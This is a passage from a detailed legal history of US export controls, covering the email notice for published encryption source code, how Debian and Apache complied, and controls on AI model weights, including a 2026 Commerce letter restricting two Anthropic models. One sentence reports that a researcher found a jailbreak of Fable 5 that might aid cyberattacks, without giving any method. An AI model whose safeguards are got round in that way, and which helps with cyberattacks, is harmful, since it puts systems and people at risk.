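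| Screening of downloads | None | Required, unless the product was "retail" |
| Later reports | None, unless the code carried a royalty | Twice a year, with exceptions |

The government eased the review requirements over time. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration removed the waiting period for the European Union and eight other countries, so companies could ship there as soon as they had filed a request. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) ended a separate notification requirement for products with weaker encryption. In 2010 it began letting companies classify many stronger products themselves if they registered and sent a yearly report. It dropped the registration requirement in 2016.

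By then the notice for source code had the stricter deadline. A company could export an ordinary encryption product first and report it the following year, while a volunteer who gave away source code still had to email the government before or at the moment of posting. The email was much shorter than the company's report but easier to forget, because a hobbyist is less likely than a company to have someone who keeps track of export rules.

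### Changes to the notice from 2000 to 2011

The January 2000 rule covered source code but not the object code compiled from it. A project could post its source code after sending an email, but had to request a review before posting the compiled program, because BXA counted free downloads of such programs as "retail" products. On October 19, 2000, BXA extended the exception to object code compiled from qualifying source code, if the object code was free apart from the cost of copying and distribution.

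In the same rule, BXA clarified that notified source code was still subject to the EAR. BXA had written in January that this code was "released from 'EI' controls", meaning the controls on encryption items, which sounded as if the government no longer controlled it at all. BXA explained that the phrase meant only a release from the mandatory procedures for restricting access to downloads.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations*, issued on June 6, 2002, removed the distinction based on royalties. License Exception TSU now covered all public encryption source code, regardless of what the author charged for commercial use, and the corresponding object code if it was also public. BIS also wrote into the regulation that the exception did not cover non-public software that contained public code.

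Until 2004, publishers had to report updates and modifications to their code, which was a practical problem because open-source programmers may revise their code many times a month. On December 9, 2004, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export and Reexport Controls Revisions* removed this requirement for code that stayed at an address the publisher had already reported. This made the rule much easier to follow, but it also made the notices less informative, because the government now had to visit the reported addresses to find out what had changed.

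On January 7, 2011, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed public object code from the EAR, provided that the corresponding source code met the conditions of the exception, including the notice. In *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), BIS reasoned that nothing in the regulations prevented people from making such software public. Once it was public, anyone could download it, so removing it from the EAR would have "no effect on export control policy".

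Both parts of this argument apply equally to source code that a publisher has reported, yet BIS kept source code under the EAR without explaining the difference. It may have wanted to preserve the notice, which was a condition of the license exception for source code. Five years later, it found another way to keep the notice.

### When notified source code left the EAR

On September 20, 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) deleted the source code provision from License Exception TSU and moved the notification requirement to § 742.15(b), part of the section on encryption items. BIS described the requirement as unchanged, but from then on, public source code and the corresponding object code stopped being subject to the EAR once the publisher had sent the notice.

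BIS got the history slightly wrong when it explained the rule, writing that object code had been eligible for TSU until then. Its own 2011 rule had already removed object code from the exception and from the EAR. The 2011 date is more reliable because BIS changed the text of the regulations that year.

The amendments also explain why today's regulations are inconsistent about whether notified source code is subject to the EAR. In 2011 BIS added an exception for object code to the definition of published software but kept source code under control. When it released source code from control in 2016, it updated the cross-reference in that definition but did not rewrite the rest of the sentence, so the old wording remains alongside new provisions that contradict it.

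Before the change in status in September 2016, an American who knowingly sent notified source code to someone in Iran violated a condition of the exception. Afterwards the EAR no longer covered the code, but separate US economic sanctions could still apply to dealings with Iran. The source code provision also dropped its ban on knowingly sending products developed with the code to countries such as Iran, although a commercial product could still be subject to the EAR in its own right.

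Publishers also became less exposed to a sudden change of policy, since BIS would now have to amend the scope of the regulations to regain control. But the agency could try to do that without inviting public comment beforehand. It put its encryption rules into effect that way in 2000, 2002 and 2004, relying on an exemption for military and foreign affairs.

After the move, the email notice was still due by the time of posting, and public source code that nobody had reported still needed a license.

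### One library from posting to copying

At any time from 2000 to 2016, a volunteer in Oregon who wrote an encryption library and posted its source code on a personal website had to email BIS and the coordinator in Fort Meade by the time the code went online. A late email would bring the code within the rules from then on, but it would not make the earlier export lawful.

From December 2004 onward, the volunteer could fix a bug a week later, or even replace the library's whole encryption method, without sending another email, because the library was still at the address the volunteer had reported. This exemption did not cover anyone who had sent the government a copy of code that was not online.

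The rule for updates before December 2004 is less certain. BXA had written that notices were necessary only for the initial export, which suggests that a bug fix needed none. But BIS described the 2004 change as removing a requirement to report updates, so it evidently believed that one had existed. Officials told Bernstein that they wanted a new notice only when he used a new or different algorithm. On that view, the volunteer could fix a bug without sending another notice.

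The volunteer then moves the library to a larger hosting site. After 2004 this required a new email even if the code had not changed, because BIS had waived further notices only for code that stayed where it was. A new address poses no new danger, but the requirement makes sense if the notice is meant to tell officials where to find the code. An old link would be useless to them, while a current one would lead them to the volunteer's latest version.

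Finally, another project copies the library, and its duties depend on what it does next:

- If its members only download the code and use it in their own work, they owe no notice, because BXA exempted later users from the start.
- If they post an unchanged copy for the public, the answer before 2016 was unclear, since a project that republishes code is doing more than using it. From September 2016 they had a good argument that no notice was due, because the volunteer's email had already taken the code out of the EAR.
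- If they change the encryption and publish the result from the United States, the safer reading is that they have produced new source code and need to send an email of their own. BXA's exemption for later users did not clearly extend to publishing a modified version.
- If they put the library into a product and keep that product's source code secret, the volunteer's notice does not help them. They have to follow the rules for commercial products.

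So the volunteer certainly had to send two emails, one for the first posting and one for the new address. Whether the other emails were necessary depended on the year and on how cautiously people read the rules.

### Why other countries needed no notice

A volunteer in Germany could have posted the same library without notifying anyone. Germany and the United States both belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member governments (41 in 2016) agree on common lists of military and dual-use items to control. Each country then implements the lists through its own laws.

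A general note to the dual-use list exempts software "in the public domain", which here means much the same as "published" in the EAR and allows the author to keep the copyright. The European Union copied this exemption into its own list of dual-use items, where it covers encryption as well as other software. Published encryption code therefore needs no license in the EU, so European governments had no need to create an exception for it or to require a notice as a condition.

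The Wassenaar members kept the General Software Note's exemption for public-domain encryption software. They removed encryption only from the part of the note that exempts mass-market software sold to the public. In its place they adopted narrower terms for mass-market encryption, which at first covered only products with keys of up to 64 bits. In January 2000 BXA referred to the "removal of encryption software from the General Software Note", which can give the impression that the public-domain exemption no longer applied to encryption.

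Wassenaar therefore did not require the American notice. Members may control more than the common lists require, and the United States chose to do so for published encryption code. BXA's regulations cited the country's Wassenaar duties as a reason for controlling encryption exports. That was correct for many commercial products, but those duties did not cover source code that anybody could already download. Because the notice was only a national requirement, the emails gave officials a limited view of published encryption code, since a programmer in Berlin could publish an equally strong library without notifying them.

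## Compliance in practice and the narrowing of 2021

Sending one email took minutes, but projects that published many programs had to build the notice into the way they released software. Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of packages, documented this publicly in unusual detail. It continued to keep its encryption packages in a separate "non-US" archive for two years after the January 2000 rule. Towns (2002), in *Cryptographic software in main archive*, called the new rules "a twisty morass of regulations" and explained that Debian had wanted a lawyer's advice before relying on them.

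In March 2002 Debian moved OpenSSL, OpenSSH and GnuPG, three widely used encryption programs, into its main archive. From then on, its software locked newly uploaded packages so that only the archive's managers could read them. Once a manager approved a package, the software emailed the government and unlocked the files. Debian also mailed printed notices in weekly batches. The template, Debian's *Unrestricted Encryption Source Code Notification*, is a formal letter addressed to a numbered room at the Commerce Department.

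By 2005 Debian was sending a notice for every new package, whether or not it contained encryption. *Bits from the ftpmasters* (Towns, signing as aj, 2005) explained that Debian would otherwise have had to check every later upload of an existing package for added encryption. Each notice meant, in effect, "this package may contain crypto, now or at some future date". This was a sensible way to avoid violations, but officials could not tell from the notices which packages contained encryption.

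The government apparently did not want these emails. Joerg (2013), in *Crypto export*, wrote that Debian still generated one for every new package but now only stored it in its own mailbox, "at request from them", in case officials asked for it. Two later mailing-list messages, Debian's *FTP Team -- call for volunteers* (2020) and Wise's *Consequences of the NEW queue's length* (2021), also mention such a request, though both writers were relying on memory. The 2020 message says the government "got bored". None of the three gives a date for the request or quotes it. They are evidence only of what officials thought of Debian's blanket notices, and officials may have valued more specific ones.

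### Apache and the Linux Foundation

The Apache Software Foundation, which publishes a widely used web server and many other programs, reduced the number of emails by giving officials the address of a single web page in every notice. According to its *Handling cryptography within an ASF release*, each project lists the location of its encryption source code on that page. A project that releases a new version can update the page without sending another email. Apache also wrote a script that generates the text of the notice.

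In other respects Apache read the rule cautiously:

- Each product needs its own notice, even if it contains a library that the library's authors or another Apache project have already reported.
- A program specially designed to work with OpenSSL needs a notice even if it does not include OpenSSL.
- The email has to go out before a programmer adds the code to Apache's public repository, where anyone can read it long before an official release.
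- Hash functions need no notice, which preserves the distinction that Bernstein had written Snuffle to mock.

If a stranger attaches encryption code to a public bug report, Apache regards the stranger, not itself, as the exporter. It also had to explain to volunteers abroad that American law affected them because the foundation is a US corporation.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, sent notices for many of them and posts copies on its website. Its *Non-Standard Cryptography* states that most if not all of the foundation's projects use only standard cryptography.

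### Small publishers and the missing notices

Organizations of this size have lawyers and release procedures, but the law firm Goodwin wrote that individuals, startups and smaller companies often overlooked the requirement (Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning*, 2021). Its account suggests this was because "encryption source code" included code that merely called encryption functions in somebody else's library. Someone who wrote a chat program could owe a notice without having written any encryption, and few such developers would have thought of themselves as exporting it.

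Goodwin gave no figures, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reported something similar to the White House budget office in 2009. *Commercial Encryption Items under Commerce Jurisdiction* is the bureau's justification for several encryption reports and notices, required by the Paperwork Reduction Act when agencies collect information from the public. BIS cited anecdotal evidence that many small businesses did not know about the requirements and so did not comply. BIS also admitted not knowing what share of published encryption source code people reported.

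BIS received 230 source code notices in 2008. It estimated that each took ten minutes, twice its estimate in 2000, for a total of 38 hours a year. Companies' twice-yearly reports on encryption exports took an estimated 8,000 hours. The notices covered only new projects and new addresses, because a project could keep updating code at the same address without sending another email. Even so, 230 seems very low for a requirement that covered any program calling an encryption library. It is unclear whether Debian was still sending its emails at the time.

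In the same filing, BIS said it did not know the share because nobody had to notify the government when making encryption source code publicly available. That was true of code in a printed book, but anyone posting code on an open website did have to notify the government. It is not surprising that hobbyists misunderstood the rule when the agency itself described it so loosely.

### What officials did with the notices

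BIS told the budget office that it did not review the notices or use them in licensing. It left them unsorted in an email inbox. Because it did not use the information, it did not audit exporters for compliance.

The NSA had more interest in them. BIS wrote that NSA staff used the encryption filings every day to learn about products' capabilities and design, but most of the detail it gave concerned filings from companies. Some companies had to send a notice before a shipment, and the NSA used these notices as they arrived, about 40 times a month. It put the source code notices in a repository that did not track their use, so BIS could give no figure for them. When BIS had to explain what would happen without the source code notices, it answered that the government could search the internet and published materials for encryption code.

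There is no public record of a notice leading the government to investigate, delay or restrict the publication of any code. The best-documented official response to the notices is the request that Debian stop sending them. Neither fact proves the notices were useless, since BIS does not publish them and the NSA would be unlikely to disclose that one had helped it break a cipher. The "head-start" that the Justice Department described to Judge Patel in 2002 was this kind of secret advantage.

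### The rule of March 29, 2021

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the email requirement for most published encryption source code on March 29, 2021. Its rule, *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), took effect without a public comment period. The rule also ended a similar requirement for encryption software that companies were still testing with users. In both cases, BIS kept the requirement for non-standard cryptography. As before, if such source code moves to a new internet address, another email is required, and anyone who sent a copy of the code must send a new copy whenever its encryption functions change.

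The same rule reduced paperwork for companies. Makers of many mass-market products no longer had to send BIS a yearly report on products they had classified themselves, and they could now classify some components, such as chips, without a BIS review.

BIS said it wanted to reduce the burden on exporters while meeting national security and foreign policy objectives. It did not explain why officials no longer needed the emails. Goodwin called the change "a subtle but important win for free speech" and the old requirement "constitutionally suspect". The rule did remove a condition on publishing, but BIS did not present it as a response to the First Amendment, and no court had found the requirement unconstitutional.

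BIS estimated that the change would reduce notices about publicly available encryption software by 80 percent. A summary by another law firm, Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security Relaxes Several Classification*, gives the figure for email notifications generally, but BIS applied it only to publicly available software. BIS separately expected a 60 percent reduction in companies' yearly reports.

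BIS reached the 60 percent by multiplying the share of yearly reports that covered only mass-market products (75 percent) by the share of products in those reports that it estimated used standard cryptography (80 percent). It didn't show how it estimated the figure for the source code notices. It may have assumed that standard cryptography was as common in published code as in mass-market products. If so, that figure was probably too low, because open-source projects have less reason than companies to use a secret method.

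Later paperwork filings do not settle the matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions and Exclusions*, filed in 2019, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions and Other Authorizations* (2025) each contain two lines that seem to cover published encryption:

| Yearly estimate | 2019 filing | 2025 filing |
|---|---|---|
| "TSU notifications" | 230 (38 hours) | 235 (39 hours) |
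| Notices for "publicly available encryption" | 282 (47 hours) | 57 (10 hours) |

Published source code had not needed License Exception TSU since 2016, so the TSU line is probably an old estimate that nobody removed. The other line fell from 282 to 57, about 80 percent, as BIS had predicted, but this is only weak evidence that the prediction was right. Twenty percent of 282 is 56.4, which rounds up to 57, so BIS may have calculated the new figure from its prediction instead of counting emails. BIS wrote only that it had adjusted the burden hours after a three-year review of responses.

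### The Wassenaar changes in the same document

Most of the 2021 document revises 22 entries on the US control list to implement decisions that the Wassenaar Arrangement's member governments made in December 2019. These revisions have nothing to do with notices. One entry, for example, now excludes shotguns designed for slaughtering domestic animals.

Some of the Wassenaar decisions concerned encryption, so the two parts are easy to confuse. The members loosened controls on products whose encryption serves only a short-range wireless network, and on some network gateways that use encryption only for administration and maintenance. Those decisions changed which products the common list covered. Wassenaar had never required the email, so the United States could drop it without asking the other members.

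### The present test

A publisher in the United States can now work through four questions about encryption source code:

1. Does the code fall under 5D002, the control list entry for encryption software? If not, the encryption notice does not apply.
2. Can anyone obtain the source code and pass it on? If not, it does not qualify as published, and the publisher must look to the rules for other encryption software.
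3. Has a recognized standards body adopted each encryption method that the code contains or uses, or has somebody otherwise published it? If so, the source code is not subject to the EAR, and the publisher does not have to send anything.
4. If the code does involve non-standard cryptography, has the publisher emailed BIS and the NSA its address or a copy? Once the publisher has done so, this code too is outside the EAR.

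Object code has the same status as the corresponding source code if both are public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current *§ 742.15 Encryption items* sets no deadline for the email. But code that uses non-standard cryptography stays subject to the EAR until the publisher sends the email, so the safe course is to send it before posting the code.

In June 2026, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security still stated that public encryption source code leaves the EAR "once the email notification per section 742.15(b) is sent". It did not mention that this section now requires an email only for non-standard cryptography. The regulation takes precedence, but a cautious volunteer who read only the guidance would send an unnecessary email for standard cryptography.

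### When publication makes an algorithm standard

The EAR define non-standard cryptography as the use of "proprietary or unpublished cryptographic functionality". This includes algorithms that no recognized standards body has adopted "and have not otherwise been published". An algorithm that has been published is therefore not non-standard, even if no standards body has approved it. For example, a weak homemade cipher stops being non-standard under this definition once someone describes it in a public blog post.

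The Linux Foundation writes that non-standard cryptography is rare in open-source projects because a project that publishes its code also publishes the algorithm, which then no longer meets the definition. On this reading, a researcher in Boston who invents a cipher and posts the source code does not have to send the notification email, because posting the code makes the cipher public.

The answer depends largely on whether the test applies just before or just after the researcher posts the code, since posting it publishes the cipher. The EAR's general treatment of published research favors the Linux Foundation's reading. The official answers of 2001 let an author send a paper abroad if sending it was what made the research public. But those answers concerned technology, and BIS has long treated encryption software differently.

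The rule's purpose also provides an argument for the other side. BIS deliberately kept the notice requirement for published source code that uses non-standard cryptography, which implies that such code can exist. The government had told Bernstein that it wanted notice when he used a new or different algorithm, and requiring notice before first publication would serve that aim. If posting the code removes the duty, officials get no email about a new cipher that its inventor publishes openly, although early notice would seem most useful in that case.

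The word "proprietary" adds another doubt, because a company can publish an algorithm and keep exclusive rights to it through a patent. Such an algorithm might count as non-standard if the phrase about publication qualifies only the examples in the definition, but not if the phrase qualifies the whole definition.

The Linux Foundation's reading fits the wording better for an ordinary open-source project, but BIS has not clearly endorsed it. The foundation advises anyone using non-standard cryptography to consult a lawyer. A researcher can avoid most of the doubt by publishing a paper that fully describes the algorithm before posting the code, so that the code implements an algorithm that is already public. The order of these two uploads could matter, which suggests that the definition does not track any difference in risk.

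### Open code that calls a closed tool

In an example from Goodwin, the requirement clearly still applies because open-source code calls a closed, proprietary encryption tool. Suppose a volunteer publishes a backup program that encrypts files with a company's tool, and the company keeps the tool's method secret. Publishing the program doesn't reveal how the encryption works, so the program uses unpublished cryptography and the volunteer must send the email.

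This example answers the objection that the Linux Foundation's reading would leave the requirement with nothing to cover. But officials would learn little from the notice, because it would lead them to the backup program, whose code shows how it passes files to the tool but not what the tool does with them. They could learn more from the company, which generally has to submit a product with non-standard cryptography to BIS for classification before exporting it. The volunteer's email would be more useful if the tool came from a foreign company that had never filed anything in the United States.

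### A notice about ordinary software

Notices about encryption code were more informative when such code was unusual. As more ordinary programs came to include or call encryption, a large project had to either search every upload for it or report everything. Debian reported everything. It complied fully, but officials received little more than a list of its packages, which was already public.

BIS had evidence of the problem when it filed its 2009 justification, but it still asked to keep collecting the notices. No member of the public commented on the request. The requirement probably lasted another 12 years because complying took most publishers very little effort and BIS did not check on those who ignored it.

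BIS limited the notice requirement to non-standard cryptography, so it covers only methods that officials cannot look up. A method leaves this category once somebody publishes it or a standards body adopts it, so the rule does not need the constant revision that a list of reportable algorithms would have required.

Some publishers kept their old procedures after the rule changed. Apache's instructions, dated May 2019, direct projects to follow them until the foundation's legal officer approves a new version, and they were still on its website in May 2025. At Debian, new packages still waited on a single server in the United States until a manager accepted them. In *Package Acceptance in Debian*, Tille (2025) listed uncertainty about export law among the causes of delay and told developers that Debian "likely no longer needs to report cryptographic packages" if it publishes the source code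 and the compiled program at the same time. In July 2025 Debian was still taking legal advice on the question, and its developers were considering moving the server abroad.

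## How US export controls have treated open model weights

Developers in the United States don't have to email BIS when they post model weights for anyone to download. The email requirement for encryption code depended on an exception to the ordinary rule on published material, and the Commerce Department has never made such an exception for model weights. It has tried to control weights that companies keep private, and in June 2026 it briefly controlled access to two models whose weights the developer had never published.

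### When weights count as published

Model weights in the United States are subject to the EAR, as is almost everything else in the country, until someone publishes them. A file on an open website counts as published if its license lets people pass on copies. The definition of "published" has two exceptions, for encryption software and for files that can be used to make a gun, and neither covers model weights.

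Publication takes only the published material outside the EAR. If a company posts one model's weights but keeps its training code and a stronger version private, both remain subject to the EAR.

Restrictive licenses create some doubt about whether a model's weights count as published. Some developers forbid certain uses of their open-weight models, such as weapons development, or require very large companies to ask for separate permission. These terms mostly restrict use rather than sharing, so the weights probably still count as published. A requirement to include a copy of the license when sharing the model is closer to the line, but ordinary open-source licenses contain similar terms, and BIS has long accepted code under those licenses as public. Weights released under a research license that forbids users to pass them on do not count as published, even if the download is free.

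A subscription that anyone may buy counts as public, so a gated download page that gives the weights to everyone who accepts the terms should count too. If the developer reviews applications and rejects some, the weights are not available to the public. The definition does not make clear whether a site counts as public if it approves nearly everyone but blocks visitors from certain countries.

### Software or technology

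The EAR's definition of software fits weights badly because it describes programs, which are sequences of instructions, whereas weights are a long list of numbers that a program uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the 2018 statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. BIS classified weights as technology in 2025, as shown by the E in their entry, 4E091; a software entry has a D, as in 5D002. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay published online in June 2026, also concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

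Whether weights count as software or technology matters only for weights that a company keeps private, because the exclusion for published material covers both categories. As software, weights would resemble object code more than source code, since nobody writes or reads them line by line. The deemed export rule applies to technology but not to object code, so classifying weights as software would let a company have foreign employees in California handle a controlled model's weights without a license.

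BIS also departed from the 1996 reasoning that kept encryption software under control even after publication because of what the software could do. Model weights are valuable almost entirely for what they do, yet BIS classified them as technology and exempted published weights from control.

### The threshold in 4E091

BIS created entry 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips. The new entry covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS regarded the amount of computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, and required a license to send these weights to any country.

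A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about four months. The threshold therefore applied only to developers with very large computing budgets, and a company could estimate in advance whether a training run would cross it.

The entry also covered some weights produced abroad, under what the law firm Faegre Drinker describes as a new "foreign direct product" rule. Such rules extend the EAR to foreign-made items because their makers used US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also required cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if they were helping to train a model covered by 4E091 for a company headquartered in certain countries, since the customer might move the finished weights to its home country.

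None of this applied to published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes BIS's explanation that the benefits of open-weight models currently outweighed their risks. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the more practical reason that nobody can contain the worldwide distribution of weights after publication. If open models became more dangerous, BIS could decide that the risks outweighed the benefits, but recalling copies would still be difficult. That difficulty is an argument against controlling weights after publication, and possibly for acting before it.

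BIS did not strictly need to exclude published weights from 4E091, because the general definition of "published" already put them outside the EAR. To control them, BIS would have had to amend that definition, as it had done for encryption, as well as delete the exclusion.

### How open models raised the threshold

Open models also affected which closed models needed a license. According to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, 4E091 did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The licensing threshold could therefore rise above 10^26 operations without a new decision by BIS.

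Suppose one company has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and another has one trained with 5 × 10^26. At first, both need a license to send the weights abroad. If a third company then publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the license requirement no longer applies to the smaller closed model. If somebody later publishes a model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations, the requirement no longer applies to the larger one either.

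This follows from the old principle that a control is pointless if foreign buyers can already get something comparable. Clinton had set that principle aside for encryption, but BIS built it into the entry for model weights. ArentFox Schiff's description does not limit the provision to models published by Americans, so a Chinese laboratory could apparently have loosened the American control by publishing a large enough model.

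But the number of training operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Another summary of the rule, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the exempt closed models as "less powerful" than the most advanced open ones. A developer with better methods can train a stronger model with less computation, so a closed model could be more capable than every open model and still be exempt because it took fewer operations to train. An inefficiently trained closed model could also need a license even though a better open model was free to download.

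Companies could classify their own models with help from BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS to classify them. ArentFox Schiff recommended asking BIS to anyone who found the comparison difficult.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

Nobody ever had to apply for a license under 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given companies 120 days from publication, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", and that BIS would not enforce it.

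The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations after its rescission was announced, and lawyers described its status differently. Miller & Chevalier (2026) called this an "informal rescission", while the Harvard Law Review essay treated the rule as already gone. The first description is more accurate, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the text only on November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the rule and confirms that it "has never been enforced".

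Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the administration had promised a replacement but had not said what form it would take. BIS's summary of the November rule lists new controls on chips and on data centers that supply computing power to Chinese companies, but none on model weights.

In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He contrasted the new administration with policymakers who had been debating a ban on such models a year earlier. Ten months after his remarks, the same administration used export controls against two closed models.

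### The letter of June 12, 2026

The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made by the AI company Anthropic. Customers use them over the internet and never receive the weights. According to Reddie, a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic. BIS uses such letters to tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports, and they can take effect immediately and in private. This one required a license to export the two models or release them to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone that day.

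Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company said it had seen only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities it found were minor and already public. Mayer Brown's account of the reported concern is more serious, describing access to unrestricted abilities to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks. The government did not explain its concern publicly.

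Commerce relied on two legal grounds, and both are open to question:

- **Emerging technology.** The 2018 export control statute lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This fits a new and powerful kind of model better than the second ground. But Commerce still had to show that customers' use of a model was an export of technology.
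- **Military intelligence.** A section of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave this concern some factual basis. That does not explain why a Canadian programmer needed a license.

In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, described the controls as "unprecedented". Mayer Brown also found no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreign person worldwide.

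### Whether using a model is an export

A person in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. The EAR treat technology as released when it is revealed to someone. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough to count as a release. BIS had also told companies, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software on someone else's server was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website.

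Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes propose a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself had warned that foreign laboratories were copying its models' abilities this way. If users can extract much of a model through its answers, there is less difference between using it and possessing it. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by drawing a comparison to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.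 But the comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, the stronger objection is that Anthropic never sent them the model in any form.

Commerce could instead have argued that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. An article in Just Security on model outputs argues that leading models can probably generate technical information that the EAR or the arms export rules already control, whatever the government does about weights. Requiring a license for specific dangerous answers would avoid the question of whether the user had received the model. Lutnick's letter did not take this approach; it named the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

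The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic might have escaped the control through the exclusion for published software. This is much less convincing than the essay's other arguments, because although hundreds of millions of people may be able to use a hosted model, none of them can copy its weights or pass them on. Users never receive the model, which helps Anthropic argue that it exported nothing but also means that it hasn't published the model.

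### The return of the models and the customer's lawsuit

On June 26 Lutnick told Anthropic in a second letter that it no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. He did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the remaining controls soon afterwards, and *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would be available to the public again on July 1.

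*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. Cody argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because people could get comparable abilities elsewhere. That may be true, but the letter also gave officials a way to negotiate over a model already in use without first writing a rule or going to court.

They could do so again. An executive order on June 2 created a voluntary government review of new models, which the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Stan (2026) reported that in October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was still promoting export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line.

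Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada. The company said the shutdown had caused its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. Legion also argued that the models or their answers were "informational materials", which the government may not restrict under its emergency economic powers.

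No ruling or dismissal appears to have been publicly reported as of early December 2026. The models' return removed the main reason for an urgent order, and the government can argue that no live dispute remains. Legion can answer that officials remain free to send another letter. Bernstein's lawsuit ended in a dismissal that left the main legal question open. If Legion's lawsuit ends the same way, the legal status of hosted access will remain unsettled.

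### Weights before publication

The main objection to the Anthropic letter would not protect a company that sends a copy of its weights abroad. The recipient gets the whole model, so the transfer is almost certainly an export. It is less clear whether BIS could use a letter to stop a developer from publishing weights.

The weights are subject to the EAR until they are published. Now that 4E091 is gone, no entry on the control list is specifically for them, so a company can generally send them to a partner in London without a license. BIS could change that immediately by sending the developer an "is informed" letter. The developer would need a license to give the partner an early copy and, if the letter were as broad as the one to Anthropic, to let foreign employees handle the weights.

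Posting the weights publicly is different because BIS can send these letters only about items subject to the EAR. The official answers of 2001 let a researcher send a paper to a foreign journal without a license. By the same reasoning, posting itself takes the weights out of the EAR, so there is no controlled export for BIS to license.

BIS could reply that the letter applies before the weights become public, when they are still controlled, and that the developer cannot escape a license requirement by violating it. This reading of the rule would be strained, because it would let officials control any unpublished paper or program by sending its author a letter, which would defeat the purpose of protecting publication. BIS might have a stronger case if the developer first uploaded the weights privately to a server in another country and planned to make them public a week later. The weights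 would be abroad but unpublished during that week, although the developer could argue that the upload was part of publishing them.

| Stage | Are the weights subject to the EAR? | Could a letter require a license? |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers in the United States | Yes | Yes, for sending them abroad or releasing them to foreign employees |
| Early copy for a foreign partner, in confidence | Yes | Yes |
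| Posting for anyone to download | Probably not, because posting publishes them | Doubtful |
| After anyone can download and share them | No | No |

BIS would have to amend the definition of "published" to have clear authority over the publication of weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list, to tell developers which models concern it. But published weights would remain outside the EAR even if they matched a 0Y521 entry.

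A license requirement for posting model weights would also be hard to distinguish from a ban, because the developer would have no customer to name, like a programmer posting encryption code in 1997. A related objection, from a Just Security article on controlling open models, is that developers would have to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access. Whether the First Amendment would allow such a control is a separate question.

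A letter might stop a release even if BIS lacked the authority to send it. Anthropic turned its models off within a day, although it disagreed with the order and had good legal arguments against it. A company that received a letter just before a release would probably also wait, because violating an export control can be a crime and the company could not undo publication. But BIS can send a letter in time only if it knows that a release is coming.

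### Controls that remain after publication

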